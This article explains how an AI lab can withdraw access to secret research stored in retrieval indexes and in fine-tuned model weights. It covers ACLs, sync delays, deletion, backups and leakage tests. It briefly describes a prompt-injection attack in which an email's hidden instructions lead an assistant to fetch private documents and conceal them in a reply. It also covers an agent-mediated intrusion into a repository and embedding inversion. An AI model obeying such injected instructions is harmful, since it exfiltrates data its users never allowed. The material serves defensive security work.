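# Withdrawing access to a lab's secrets from retrieval systems and from model weights

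## What has to be withdrawn, and where it is stored

AI labs hold a large body of unpublished research, such as training methods, experiment results and plans for future models. They also run internal models for their own staff, which are more useful to researchers if they can answer questions about the lab's own work. A lab can give a model this knowledge by retrieval or by training. With retrieval, the documents stay in a searchable store, and the system fetches passages when someone asks a question. With training, the model learns from the documents in advance, and the knowledge is stored in its weights. The choice matters most when the lab later wants to withdraw the knowledge from a person, a group of staff or the model.

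### Retrieval

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system cuts each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system stores the passages and their embeddings together in a searchable retrieval index. When a researcher types a question, the system computes an embedding for it, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the model's prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. OpenAI's in-house data agent is a public example of an internal tool that looks up company information.

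None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and store what the model learned. The retrieval system only adds passages to the prompt.

Each document in the index can carry an access control list (ACL), which names the people, groups or programs that may read it. The system can check the ACL against the identity of the person asking before any passage reaches the prompt. The lab can withdraw a document by hard deletion, which means removing it from the store and rebuilding the index without it. It can also use query-time filtering, which keeps the document in the index but drops it from the results of anyone who may not see it.

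### Training

Labs usually train an existing model on their documents by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts. The model predicts each next word in the documents, and after each batch the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model can then answer questions about the documents without having them in its prompt. Each step typically changes most of the weights, so no weight belongs to a single document and there is nowhere to attach a document's ACL. The lab can still decide who may use the model as a whole, and Microsoft's rule for fine-tuned models works at that level. Labs can also keep the new knowledge in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to a model or remove from it.

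When a lab removes knowledge from a model's weights, the forget set is the group of training documents whose influence it wants to remove. Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model so that no part of the result was trained on the forget set. Approximate unlearning means adjusting the trained weights until the model behaves as if it had not been trained on the forget set. Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training.

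An audit trail is a record that lets a lab establish who or what had access to which information, and when. Data lineage is the record of which documents went into which training run and which models descend from that run.

Little is publicly known about whether AI labs train internal models on their own unpublished research, though they use AI heavily in that research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) relays OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search or a code editor.) The figure doesn't show whether the agents look up the lab's research or learned it in training.

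Companies outside the leading labs have disclosed more, and their experience suggests why a lab might want to train. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes the software company C3 AI, whose proprietary type system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 percent of the company's internal coding evaluation. Agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60 percent, but each response then took about two minutes. Lorica's interpretation is that the models had access to the information but had not really learned how the system worked. A lab's private methods are also absent from public data, so the same argument could apply to them, although this is an inference from one company's coding test. Lorica also reports a drawback to training at Thomson Reuters, where simple fine-tuning improved the tasks it targeted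 but made other abilities worse.

### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab has 600 staff, who all use its internal research model. One of its projects, Harbour, has 30 members and 400 documents: experiment logs, design notes, and records of some failed ideas that took months to rule out. Dana, one of the 30 members, moves to another team.

Suppose first that the 400 documents sit in a retrieval index, with ACLs that name the 30 members. The other 570 staff use the same model but get answers without Harbour material. When Dana moves, the lab removes Dana's name from the ACLs, leaving 29 names.

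Now suppose the lab fine-tuned the model on the 400 documents. All 600 staff, twenty times as many people as the project admitted, then query a model whose weights hold Harbour's results. Dana's move does not change the model. She may not be able to get every detail out of it, since a model can't always reproduce the documents it was trained on, but the lab has no list of the details she could get.

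### Three reasons to withdraw access

Revocation is the withdrawal of access the lab once allowed. Most security rules tie it to need-to-know, the principle that a person or model may read something only if its current task requires it. Three events can end that need. An employee may leave or change role, as Dana does. The lab may close a project to most of its staff, for example because the results proved more sensitive than expected. Or the lab may withdraw the model's clearance, for example because it wants to open the model to contractors or no longer trusts its behavior.

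In each case the lab wants to stop further reading and disclosure, and to know what exposure has already occurred. The steps required depend on the event.

| Event | No further reading | No further disclosure | Record of past exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana changes team | Her searches return no Harbour passages | The model tells her nothing from Harbour | Which Harbour documents and answers she saw |
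| Harbour closes to most staff | Only the few remaining readers can fetch the 400 documents | The model tells everyone else nothing from Harbour | Everyone who saw Harbour material, directly or through the model |
| The model loses clearance | The model can fetch no Harbour document for anyone | Nothing it took in earlier reaches its answers | What the model read or trained on, and which later models descend from it |

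Standard security practice has long included withdrawing access from people who leave an organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out procedures for this in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Under PS-4, the control on personnel termination, an organisation must disable a leaver's system access within a set period, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview on security topics and collect security-related property. It must also keep access to the information the leaver controlled. NIST notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the person about the termination.

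PS-5, the control on personnel transfer, is milder. The organisation reviews whether the person still needs each access right and changes those that no longer fit the new job. The actions NIST lists include giving people access to official records they could see in their old post. Dana might therefore be allowed to keep a few Harbour documents that her new team depends on, while losing the rest. An index with an ACL on each document makes this possible, but a fine-tuned model's ordinary access settings only control whether she can use the model at all.

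AC-2, on account management, applies when a project closes. It requires organisations to notify account managers when an individual's need-to-know changes. NIST also recognises that if an administrator removes someone from a group, the system may not enforce the change until that person next tries to open the file. Where that is too slow, the organisation has to find another way to revoke access immediately.

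The catalogue's closest rule for models is AC-6, least privilege. It allows only the access needed for assigned tasks, and it applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent that searches an index for Dana is such a process, and should see no more than she may. A more specific control, AC-6(8), bars software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, because that person could otherwise indirectly gain access the organisation never granted. The fine-tuned Harbour model fits this description well, because 570 people can run it and it was trained on documents they may not read. But NIST wrote the control for permissions rather than for knowledge inside a trained model, so it applies here only by analogy.

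Some organisations that follow the catalogue adopt only part of it. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services, sorts the controls into three baselines. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* includes termination and transfer in all three, but lets each organisation set the deadline for cutting off a leaver. In FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, the rule against over-privileged software appears only in Class D, the fullest baseline, and the control on the timing of revocation appears in none. Ordinary practice is much stricter about closing a leaver's accounts than about limiting what software can reach on someone's behalf.

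### What a departing employee keeps

An employer cannot make a person forget what they have learned. Access controls apply only within the system, and NIST notes that an organisation may need additional means to keep the constraints in force once information has left the system. For people, those means are mainly contractual. Staff sign access agreements, including nondisclosure agreements, before they get access. At the exit interview, the employer reminds them of those agreements and of possible limits on future employment. An optional addition to PS-4 requires leavers to sign an acknowledgement of the legally binding requirements that still apply after they leave.

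The lab cannot selectively delete what a fine-tuned model learned about Harbour, any more than it can with an employee. But it also has no equivalent of the employee's contract for the model. A signed promise works because the person understands it and risks consequences for breaking it, such as losing a job or being sued. A lab can instruct a model not to discuss Harbour, and the model may usually comply, but the instruction only affects its answers and does not remove the knowledge. The model could also reveal a Harbour result to far more people than Dana might tell over lunch, since any of 600 people could get it from the model on the same afternoon.

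However, a lab has powers over a model that no employer has over a person. It can ask the model ten thousand test questions and examine the answers. It can also limit who may use the model, go back to a copy from before the fine-tuning, or switch the model off.

The lab cannot withdraw what people have already read. If Dana asked the model about Harbour in March and changed team in June, she still has the answer in her memory and perhaps in her notes, whether it came from an index or from weights. The lab can still hold her to her agreement, which is easier if it knows what she saw.

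### OpenAI in October and November 2026

Two sets of reports about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brought these questions into the news in the autumn of 2026. The first, on 1 October, covered the departure of three employees who, the company says, mishandled sensitive information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the three gave company details, some of them about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. Constantin does not connect the disclosure with an internal model.

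The facts are in dispute. Constantin describes those fired as two safety researchers and a research programme manager, while ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that all three were safety researchers and that they accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the researchers responded that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs. That argument is about permission to pass information on. To settle it, a lab needs a record of what it authorised people to share and with whom, which an audit trail of who had read which document would not provide.

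On 3 November Reuters reported on much older complaints, in a story that AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company said some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service. One of the sources and OpenAI said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights.

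An intrusion a few weeks earlier had shown how an agent can extend an employee's access. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at the security startup Hacktron compromised OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used one employee's environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get into the shared repository. They opened one harmless proposal for a code change and stopped, without reading the source code. So when an employee leaves, the lab has to close the connections held by that person's agents as well as the person's own login.

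The Reuters story also covers an engineer whom federal agents arrested in October over a hidden recording device. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for staff to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These weren't research documents, but the tool made them easy to find. The shared code repository was dense and complicated, which may have put off some would-be attackers in the past, but AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. A lab can no longer count on files being hard to find, so it has to rely on permissions to protect them.

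## Changing permissions and deleting documents in an index

When Dana leaves Harbour, the lab has to stop the retrieval system from giving her any of the project's 400 documents, while the other 29 members keep their access. If the project closes, the lab may also want to delete the documents. Deletion is a separate operation, because changing permissions affects what the system returns when someone searches but leaves the stored documents in place.

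### Finding every copy

The lab first has to work out which entries in the index the withdrawal covers. A manager will probably ask for "everything from Harbour", but the system can only act on particular records. Someone has to map the request to a fixed list of document identifiers, including aliases, redirects and duplicates, which Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) call resolution in *Deletion Isn’t Enough*. They recommend logging this mapping, because otherwise nobody can check later whether the system stopped exposing the right documents.

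Harbour's 400 documents probably exist as more than 400 files. A design note might exist as a shared document, a PDF attached to a message, and a copy in another team's folder. At 20 passages per document, the 400 documents also become 8,000 index entries, not counting copies. Tavakoli and Sanderson cite a report that OpenAI's file search tool returned snippets from a deleted file, which suggests that the deletion had not removed everything the system had made from the file.

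### One group change

An index usually holds its own copy of each document's permissions. Microsoft's commercial search service, Azure AI Search, can index files from SharePoint, the company's document storage product. SharePoint permissions pass down from site to library to folder to file unless someone overrides them. When the service indexes a file, it collects the users and groups with access at each level, works out the resulting access control list (ACL) and stores it with the file's entry. If the service splits files into passages, Microsoft requires the ACL on every passage because the filter checks each one separately.

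Suppose Harbour's ACLs list its 30 members individually. To remove Dana, the lab has to edit 400 ACLs and update 8,000 passages. If the ACLs instead name a single group, "harbour-members", an administrator can end her access to all 400 documents at once by removing her from the group, without updating any of the passages. Long lists of names can also exceed a system's limits. For files in Azure Data Lake Storage, Microsoft supports at most 32 ACL entries and warns that search might not enforce permissions beyond that number, so Harbour could add only two more members to its list.

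Removing Dana from the group is enough only if nothing else gives her access to the documents. Azure AI Search lets a user read a document if its ACL contains either her own ID or the ID of one of her groups. If a colleague once shared a design note with Dana by name, she can still read it after leaving the group, so the administrator also has to look for direct grants.

### The check at query time

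When Dana next searches, the application sends her question with a token that identifies her. Azure AI Search takes her user ID from the token and fetches her group memberships from Microsoft's directory. It adds these to her query as a filter and returns only passages with a matching ACL. Because she is no longer in "harbour-members", no Harbour passage reaches the model's prompt. If the permission lookup fails, the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results.

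All this depends on the application passing on the right identity. In some of Microsoft's preview versions from before November 2025, a request with a service key but no user token returned every document, so an application that omitted the token could have shown them to anyone. Requests without a user token now return no protected content. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns in *Document-level access controls* that its retrieval service filters by whatever identity the application supplies and cannot verify it.

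An answer can also reach more people than the one who asked. If a Harbour member asks the model about the project in a chat channel that Dana still reads, checking only the member's permissions lets Dana see the answer. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieval must check the permissions of everyone in the interaction. In their example, an assistant drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Bob can hide instructions in his email that lead the assistant to fetch documents only Alice may read and to conceal their contents in the reply. The attack can succeed even when people review both the email and the draft. Under the proposed rule, the assistant could fetch only documents that both Alice and Bob may read.

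### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply the ACLs before the similarity search, so that it searches only passages the asker may read, or it can search everything and then drop the forbidden results. Both are forms of query-time filtering.

Filtering afterwards is easier to build but can give poor results. Suppose Dana asks a question close to Harbour's subject, the system fetches the ten closest passages, and nine of them come from Harbour. She gets one passage, even if the index holds dozens of others that are relevant and open to her. The system can fetch more candidates, but it then uses most of its computation on passages she can't see. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) covers this problem in detail. Building a separate index for each role avoids the waste, but a passage shared by five roles must be stored five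 times. Some newer methods keep one index and adapt its structure so that a search can stay close to the permitted passages.

Late filtering is also less secure because the forbidden text has already left the store when the filter runs, so a single bug can let it into the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the method "insufficient alone". The system in its running example filters inside the store, filters again afterwards as a backup, and keeps the most restricted material in a separate storage area.

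The experimental evidence is weaker than the agreement on this point suggests. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), simulated bugs in application-level filters leaked data on two of 1,000 queries (0.2 percent), while filtering inside the database leaked nothing. The 0.2 percent depends on which bugs were simulated, so it doesn't predict a real lab's error rate. A survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones, but the figures it gives for database filtering are the same 0.2 percent and zero. The design itself provides a stronger argument, because a system can't leak a passage it never fetched. Even a rate of 0.2 percent would matter at the invented lab. If its 600 staff each asked 20 questions a day, about 24 answers a day would draw on forbidden material.

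### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles permissions in an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The data platform behind the agent has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, and the research organisation is among the teams that use the agent.

The agent can draw on documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion. OpenAI's system computes embeddings for these documents and stores them with their permissions. When an employee asks a question, a retrieval service handles access control and caching. Xu and colleagues describe all of the agent's access as strictly pass-through, meaning, for example, that employees can query only database tables they already have permission to use. If an employee lacks access, the agent tells them so or uses other datasets that they may see.

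For tables, this means an employee who loses access in the underlying system also loses it through the agent. Documents are harder to judge, because the retrieval service relies on stored permissions and a cache. Xu and colleagues don't say how often those permissions are refreshed or how long the cache lasts. They mention a daily process that prepares descriptions of tables for retrieval, but permissions may follow another schedule. The agent can also save corrections to a memory that all its users share, and a document's ACL doesn't automatically cover what is saved there.

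OpenAI has changed how the product it sells to other companies gets access to their documents. AuthZed, which supplies permission software, reports that OpenAI used that software to replicate the permissions on more than 37 billion customer documents for apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* told administrators that permission changes would apply only after the next refresh. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the company had retired administrator-managed syncing by 16 October and directed customers to apps that read the source in real time. The notes give no reason, so the delay may not have been the motive, but real-time access removes one place where an old permission can persist.

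### How long a withdrawn permission can last

In a system that copies permissions on a schedule, an old permission stays in force until the next synchronisation, and a cache can keep it in force longer. The longest exposure is therefore the sum of the synchronisation interval, the time the synchronisation takes to run, and the cache lifetime.

Suppose the lab copies group memberships into its retrieval system every 60 minutes and lets the system reuse a permission decision for 15 minutes. An administrator removes Dana from a group just after the 12:00 copy, so the system treats her as a member until 13:00. If she searches just before then, the system stores a new decision to allow access and can reuse it until almost 13:15. Dana can therefore keep her access for up to 75 minutes after she is removed.

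The typical wait is shorter, since most changes happen partway through an interval. In *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), a system that checked for changes every two seconds took 0.9 seconds on average to index a new record, and just over two seconds at worst. The test used new records, but permission changes detected by the same kind of check should have similar delays.

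Even a short delay is more serious with agents because they can search quickly. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per time step and holds a permission that lasts 60 steps. After revocation, the agent carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations, which is the rate multiplied by the duration. When the system rechecked permission after every 50 operations, the number fell to 50. The table applies the same multiplication to an agent that makes ten searches a minute for Dana. All the intervals in the table are assumptions.

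| Source of group memberships | Cache lifetime | Longest exposure | Searches in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied once a day | 15 minutes | 24 hours 15 minutes | 14,550 |
| Copied once an hour | 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 750 |
| Fetched live | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Fetched live | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |

The last row resembles what AWS describes for SharePoint documents. Its service first filters documents using the ACLs from the last synchronisation, then checks the user's current access in SharePoint to each remaining candidate. AWS expects a recent change to take effect within about two minutes. In an urgent case, a lab should be able to avoid even that delay by clearing the cache and forcing a synchronisation as soon as it removes the person.

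Azure AI Search picks up a new ACL on an individual SharePoint file at its next indexing run, but it doesn't automatically pick up a change that files inherit from a parent folder. If an administrator closes Harbour by changing one folder's permissions, the index keeps using the old ACLs until someone requests a permission refresh. The administrator could easily assume that the index has already updated.

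If a cache stores search results by question alone, Dana could receive passages that the system fetched for a colleague who asked the same thing. The cache also has to account for the asker's permissions.

### The "new enemy" problem

A delay can let Dana read new documents as well as ones she has already seen. Suppose an administrator removes her from Harbour at 12:01, and a colleague waits for this before adding the results of a new experiment at 12:10. If the index picks up new text within a minute but copies permissions only on the hour, Dana can read those results.

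*Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that stores and checks access control lists (ACLs) for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The paper gives an example of what Google's engineers call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's ACL, so if the system ignores the order of these events, Bob may be able to read them.

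The obvious solution is to use the latest ACL for every check. But Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in tens of data centres around the world, and confirming the latest version would require slow communication between them. Google uses consistency tokens instead, which it calls zookies:

1. When someone is about to save new content, the application asks Zanzibar to check that person's permission against the latest ACLs.
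2. Zanzibar returns a token containing a timestamp later than every ACL change made before that point. The application stores the token with the new content.
3. When someone tries to read the content, the application sends the token back. Zanzibar must then use ACL data at least as recent as the timestamp.

In the Harbour example, the new results would carry a token from 12:10. Any check on them would have to use permissions from 12:10 or later, which reflect Dana's removal at 12:01. This works only if timestamps reliably match the order of events across data centres, which Google's Spanner database ensures. Zanzibar can still use slightly older ACLs for older content, so it can answer most checks from local data. It handles more than 95 percent of checks within 10 milliseconds.

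An access check that uses the token on an older Harbour document may still let Dana in for a while, because the token's timestamp is from before her removal. To cut her off immediately, the lab needs the token that Zanzibar returns when the group is changed. The application can then require later checks to use data at least as recent as that token. Zanzibar can also list everyone who has access to a document, including through nested groups, which would help an administrator find the direct grants that remain after Dana's removal from the group.

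A single lab doesn't need a system as large as Zanzibar, which holds more than two trillion ACLs, but it can have the same problem whenever text and permissions reach its index on different schedules. A simple precaution is to hide new or edited passages until the index's permissions are at least as recent as the text.

### Deleting the documents

Query-time filtering suits Dana's move because other people still need the documents. When nobody needs them, the lab can delete them, but this is harder than deleting files from a folder. Many indexes arrange their embeddings in a graph, most commonly a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each embedding to others with similar meanings. A search starts at one embedding and follows links towards those closest to the question. Removing an embedding can break the paths that searches use to reach its neighbours.

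*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three ways of deleting entries from a graph-based index. Logical deletion marks an entry as deleted and leaves it out of results, but keeps it in the graph. Physical deletion removes the entry and its links without rebuilding the index. Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining entries. Physical deletion and rebuilding both remove the data from memory. In the paper's tests on HNSW, logical deletion was the fastest, but search accuracy declined with repeated deletions. Rebuilding gave the best search performance but took a lot of computation.

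They therefore propose that systems needing high accuracy compromise by using logical deletion until accuracy is about to fall below a target, then rebuilding the index. This suits a shop removing out-of-stock products, but it would leave the embeddings of a lab's secret in the index until search quality required a rebuild. A lab that wants to remove Harbour should use physical deletion or set a rebuild deadline that doesn't depend on accuracy.

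Entries marked as deleted can be recovered. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three vector databases and tried to delete 500 of them. In ChromaDB, normal requests no longer returned the deleted entries, but they recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file, almost unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS had no delete function. Weaviate's storage grew slightly after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the data, but they couldn't extract the embeddings to confirm this.

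An embedding can reveal part of the original text. In one study, researchers used Vec2Text, a model that guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target and revises the guess to bring the two closer. From deleted biographies of 98 living people, it recovered 25.5 percent of the names and 46.4 percent of the locations. The reconstructed sentences were rough, scoring about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the original wording, compared with around 0.07 for generic text.

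Results varied greatly with the material. Real intensive-care notes scored close to zero at first. Training the tool on medical text and changing its search settings raised the score to 0.232 on the notes the researchers kept. Embeddings from an OpenAI model scored only 0.02 because the tool had learned to invert a different model. A lab's experiment logs, full of jargon and abbreviations, are probably more like hospital notes than biographies, so an outsider with a stolen index might recover little at first. An insider who could use the lab's embedding model and had similar documents to train on could recover more.

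Embedding inversion requires access to the storage files, so Dana couldn't do it through the search tool. Someone with that access may not need the attack, because many systems store the passage text alongside the embedding. The attack matters most when a lab has deleted the text and assumes the remaining embeddings are harmless.

### Backups

Rebuilding an index has no effect on copies made earlier. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that an attacker who copied the index before a rebuild could reconstruct text just as well afterwards. Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when the lab wants to delete them. In their test this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero. The method fails if a copy of the key survives, and an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on disk. The lab would also have to encrypt the embeddings before backing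 them up, since destroying a key doesn't affect an unencrypted copy.

Restoring a backup can undo a withdrawal by accident. If the lab deletes Harbour in June, then loses a disk in July and restores its index from a May backup, all 400 documents return. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) recommends keeping a record of every revoked item for as long as any old copy exists, and applying that record during each restore or rebuild.

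Permissions need similar protection. If the May backup also contains the ACLs and group lists, restoring it makes Dana a Harbour member again. The design in *Everything Is a VisionBlock* (2026) avoids this by keeping ACLs in a separate database that never rolls back with the content. A lab could do the same with its index, so that restored documents always have current permissions.

### Giving Dana 40 documents instead of none

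The lab might decide that Dana still needs 40 of the 400 documents in her new job, such as the evaluation results her new team relies on. An administrator can create a second group, "harbour-evaluations", and add it to the ACLs of those 40 documents. At 20 passages per document, this means updating 800 index entries once. When Dana moves, the administrator takes her out of the main group and adds her to the smaller one.

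Her searches then take no more computation than before, because the system still compares her groups with the ACLs on the passages, however many documents match. If three more people later need the same 40 documents, the administrator adds them to the group without changing the index. With a separate index for each role, the lab would have to store the 800 shared passages twice.

Most of the work is deciding which 40 documents Dana needs and labelling them correctly. If a document mixes evaluation results with training methods, a document-level ACL can't separate the two, so the lab would have to split the document or give its passages different ACLs.

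### Wrong labels

The most serious weakness of an index is that it applies incorrect permissions as reliably as correct ones. A document with the wrong label stays exposed until someone notices, and people who shouldn't have access can find it with an ordinary question. By comparison, most synchronisation delays end at the next update, and recovering deleted embeddings requires access to storage. There is little public evidence on how often permissions are wrong at AI labs. But an index that copied the old permissions on OpenAI's shared code repository would have returned details of sensitive projects to staff who didn't work on them.

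Everyday work can also expose documents to the wrong people. A Harbour member might paste a result into a company-wide channel or save a log in a folder that all 600 staff can read. The new copy takes the permissions of its new location, so removing Dana from "harbour-members" doesn't change who can read it. Tavakoli and Sanderson explain that the lab wants to protect facts, which can each appear in many records, but the system restricts access to individual records.

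Sensitivity labels, which mark a document as confidential wherever it goes, help only if every route to the document enforces them. Azure AI Search uses the labels as they stood at the last indexing run, so Microsoft warns that a recent change may not take effect until the next one. OpenAI's retired Teams sync let administrators exclude messages by label, but ChatGPT could also read messages through the regular Teams app, where the filter didn't apply. OpenAI advised administrators who needed the filter to switch off reading through the regular app.

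A lab can reduce these errors by making new project documents private by default and refusing to return any passage without an ACL. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* advises administrators to test a policy change with fresh requests for one item the user should see and one the user shouldn't. For Harbour, an administrator could search for the project's name, code names and main findings with Dana's permissions, then repeat the search with a special permission that ignores ACLs. Any Harbour passage in Dana's results has the wrong label or comes from a copy the lab missed. The second search can help find copies that Dana can't see but others may be able to. Both searches will miss a finding described in words the administrator didn't think to try.

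## What remains after a document leaves the index

Even if the lab removes every copy of Harbour's 400 documents from the index, its internal model may still reveal what the project found. Deletion stops the system from fetching the documents, but it doesn't remove the facts the lab wants to protect, such as which training method failed and why, from other places where they appear.

### Documents and facts

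Tavakoli and Sanderson illustrate the problem with a record that contains three facts: Alice works at Acme Corp, Bob is her colleague, and Alice has a certain medical condition. A new policy forbids disclosing the condition, but the system can only allow or block the whole record. Blocking it may leave the system unable to identify Bob, while allowing it may lead the model to disclose Alice's condition when answering a question about Bob.

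Blocking the record also fails if the fact can reach an answer another way. A permitted document may repeat it, as when a monthly report to all 600 staff mentions that Harbour's method did not scale. The model may infer it from several permitted documents, such as a budget showing that Harbour's computing allocation ended in March and a calendar entry for a review in the same week. The fact may also be in the model's weights from training.

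The main risk depends on how the company built the system. If it connects an off-the-shelf model to private documents, Tavakoli and Sanderson expect most failures to come from permissions, since the model probably wasn't trained on them. If the company has also fine-tuned the model on those documents, withdrawn content can remain in both the index and the weights.

### The same questions before and after deletion

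Tavakoli and Sanderson tested a small retrieval system on FEVER, a public collection of factual claims linked to Wikipedia pages. They chose a set of pages to revoke and asked 1,000 questions about facts on them. They also asked 8,268 lawful questions, whose answers were on other pages, to see whether the withdrawal harmed ordinary searches. The system ranked pages with BM25, which scores each page by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The system then passed the ten highest-ranked pages to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers instructed it to cite evidence where possible and to abstain if the permitted pages did not support an answer.

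They ran the same questions before revocation, after hard deletion, and with query-time filtering.

| Measure | Before revocation | Hard deletion | Query-time filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that disclosed the forbidden fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Abstentions | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Other answers that included a citation | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval quality on lawful questions (MRR) | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

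Disclosures fell from 170 answers to five after deletion and to ten under filtering. The difference between five and ten is too small to show that deletion is safer. Abstentions explain only part of the fall, because the disclosure rate among answers where the model did not abstain also dropped, from 19.3 percent to 0.7 percent after deletion.

In one kind of failure, the system retrieved only permitted pages for a question about someone's birthplace, but the model still gave the withdrawn answer. Checking the retrieved pages would have missed this, and so would checking the citations, because few answers still had any. The lab therefore has to test the model's answers as well as the index's results.

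Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top of the results the first correct page appears. A question scores 1 if that page is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/4 if it is fourth, and 0 if it is not in the top ten. The table gives the average multiplied by 100.

Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the fall to 40.4 under filtering to weaker pages moving up to replace the revoked ones. This is doubtful, because deletion also moves the remaining pages up and did not reduce the score. The lawful questions exclude any whose correct page was revoked, so removing revoked pages can only raise a correct page's rank or leave it unchanged. A correct page ranked third, below one revoked page, would move to second, and its score would rise from 0.33 to 0.5. A filter that removed only the revoked pages should therefore have scored at least 52.3. Perhaps the filter also removed some permitted pages, for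 instance by matching page aliases too broadly, but the reported results don't identify the cause. They are weak evidence that filtering itself harms lawful searches.

The disclosure rates may not carry over to an AI lab either. Tavakoli and Sanderson present their figures as illustrative, and they tested one retrieval method with one small, older model. They took the facts from Wikipedia, which the model had very probably seen in training, and did not fine-tune the model on the test material.

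### Secrets the model never saw

A base model trained without Harbour's documents cannot recall them. Once it can no longer retrieve any copy, it should be no more likely to state a Harbour finding than a model that never had access. The 0.5 percent that remained in the Wikipedia test should fall to whatever the model can guess or work out.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a message containing an invented secret code, then deleted the message. A matched agent went through the same steps without ever receiving the code. Both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its weights never changed. The agent that had not seen the codes recovered none in two sets of 200 trials. The agent that had received the codes also recovered none if its memory held only individual messages. But if the system had written a summary before the deletion, one direct question recovered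 the code in 68 percent of trials in one set and 64 percent in the other.

The summary joined the messages word for word, so it kept more detail than many real summaries would. But a complete copy wasn't necessary to recover a secret. In another test, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of each code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed the full code in 62 to 99 percent of trials. With one part missing, they never recovered the full code, but they often disclosed the other two parts. A lab could have the same problem if separate permitted documents each describe one component of a secret method.

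In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), Raeesi and Roed studied models designed to keep facts in a database instead of in their weights. After they deleted facts from the database, almost none leaked from the weights. Most of the remaining correct answers came from retrieving closely related entries.

Research findings are easier to guess than random codes. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, asked two small OpenAI models about fictional authors without giving them any information about those authors. They still answered 32.5 and 35 percent of the questions correctly, according to a model that graded the answers. A strong model might work out from published research why Harbour's method failed. To measure what the index has leaked, the lab should ask the same model the same questions without access to Harbour material and compare the results.

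It should also search the full text of the answers. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, two models were scored as recovering no codes because their replies did not match the format the scoring program expected. One model's raw replies contained the correct code in 77 of 104 cases, and the other's in 78.

### What left the index before the withdrawal

By the time the lab withdraws a document, people and agents may have used it for months. The text can persist in several places.

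| Where Harbour text may be | Who may see it | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| A running agent's prompt | The person using the agent | End the session, or recheck permissions before each model call |
| An agent's saved memories | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Delete the memories or rebuild them without Harbour |
| Summaries and stored answers | Anyone with access to them | Withdraw them and rebuild them from other sources |
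| Code and notebooks | Anyone with access to the repository | Restrict or rewrite the affected files |
| Reports and messages | Their recipients | Restrict the copies and remind recipients of their obligations |

If the lab later trains a model on transcripts of its assistant's conversations, retrieved text can also enter that model's weights.

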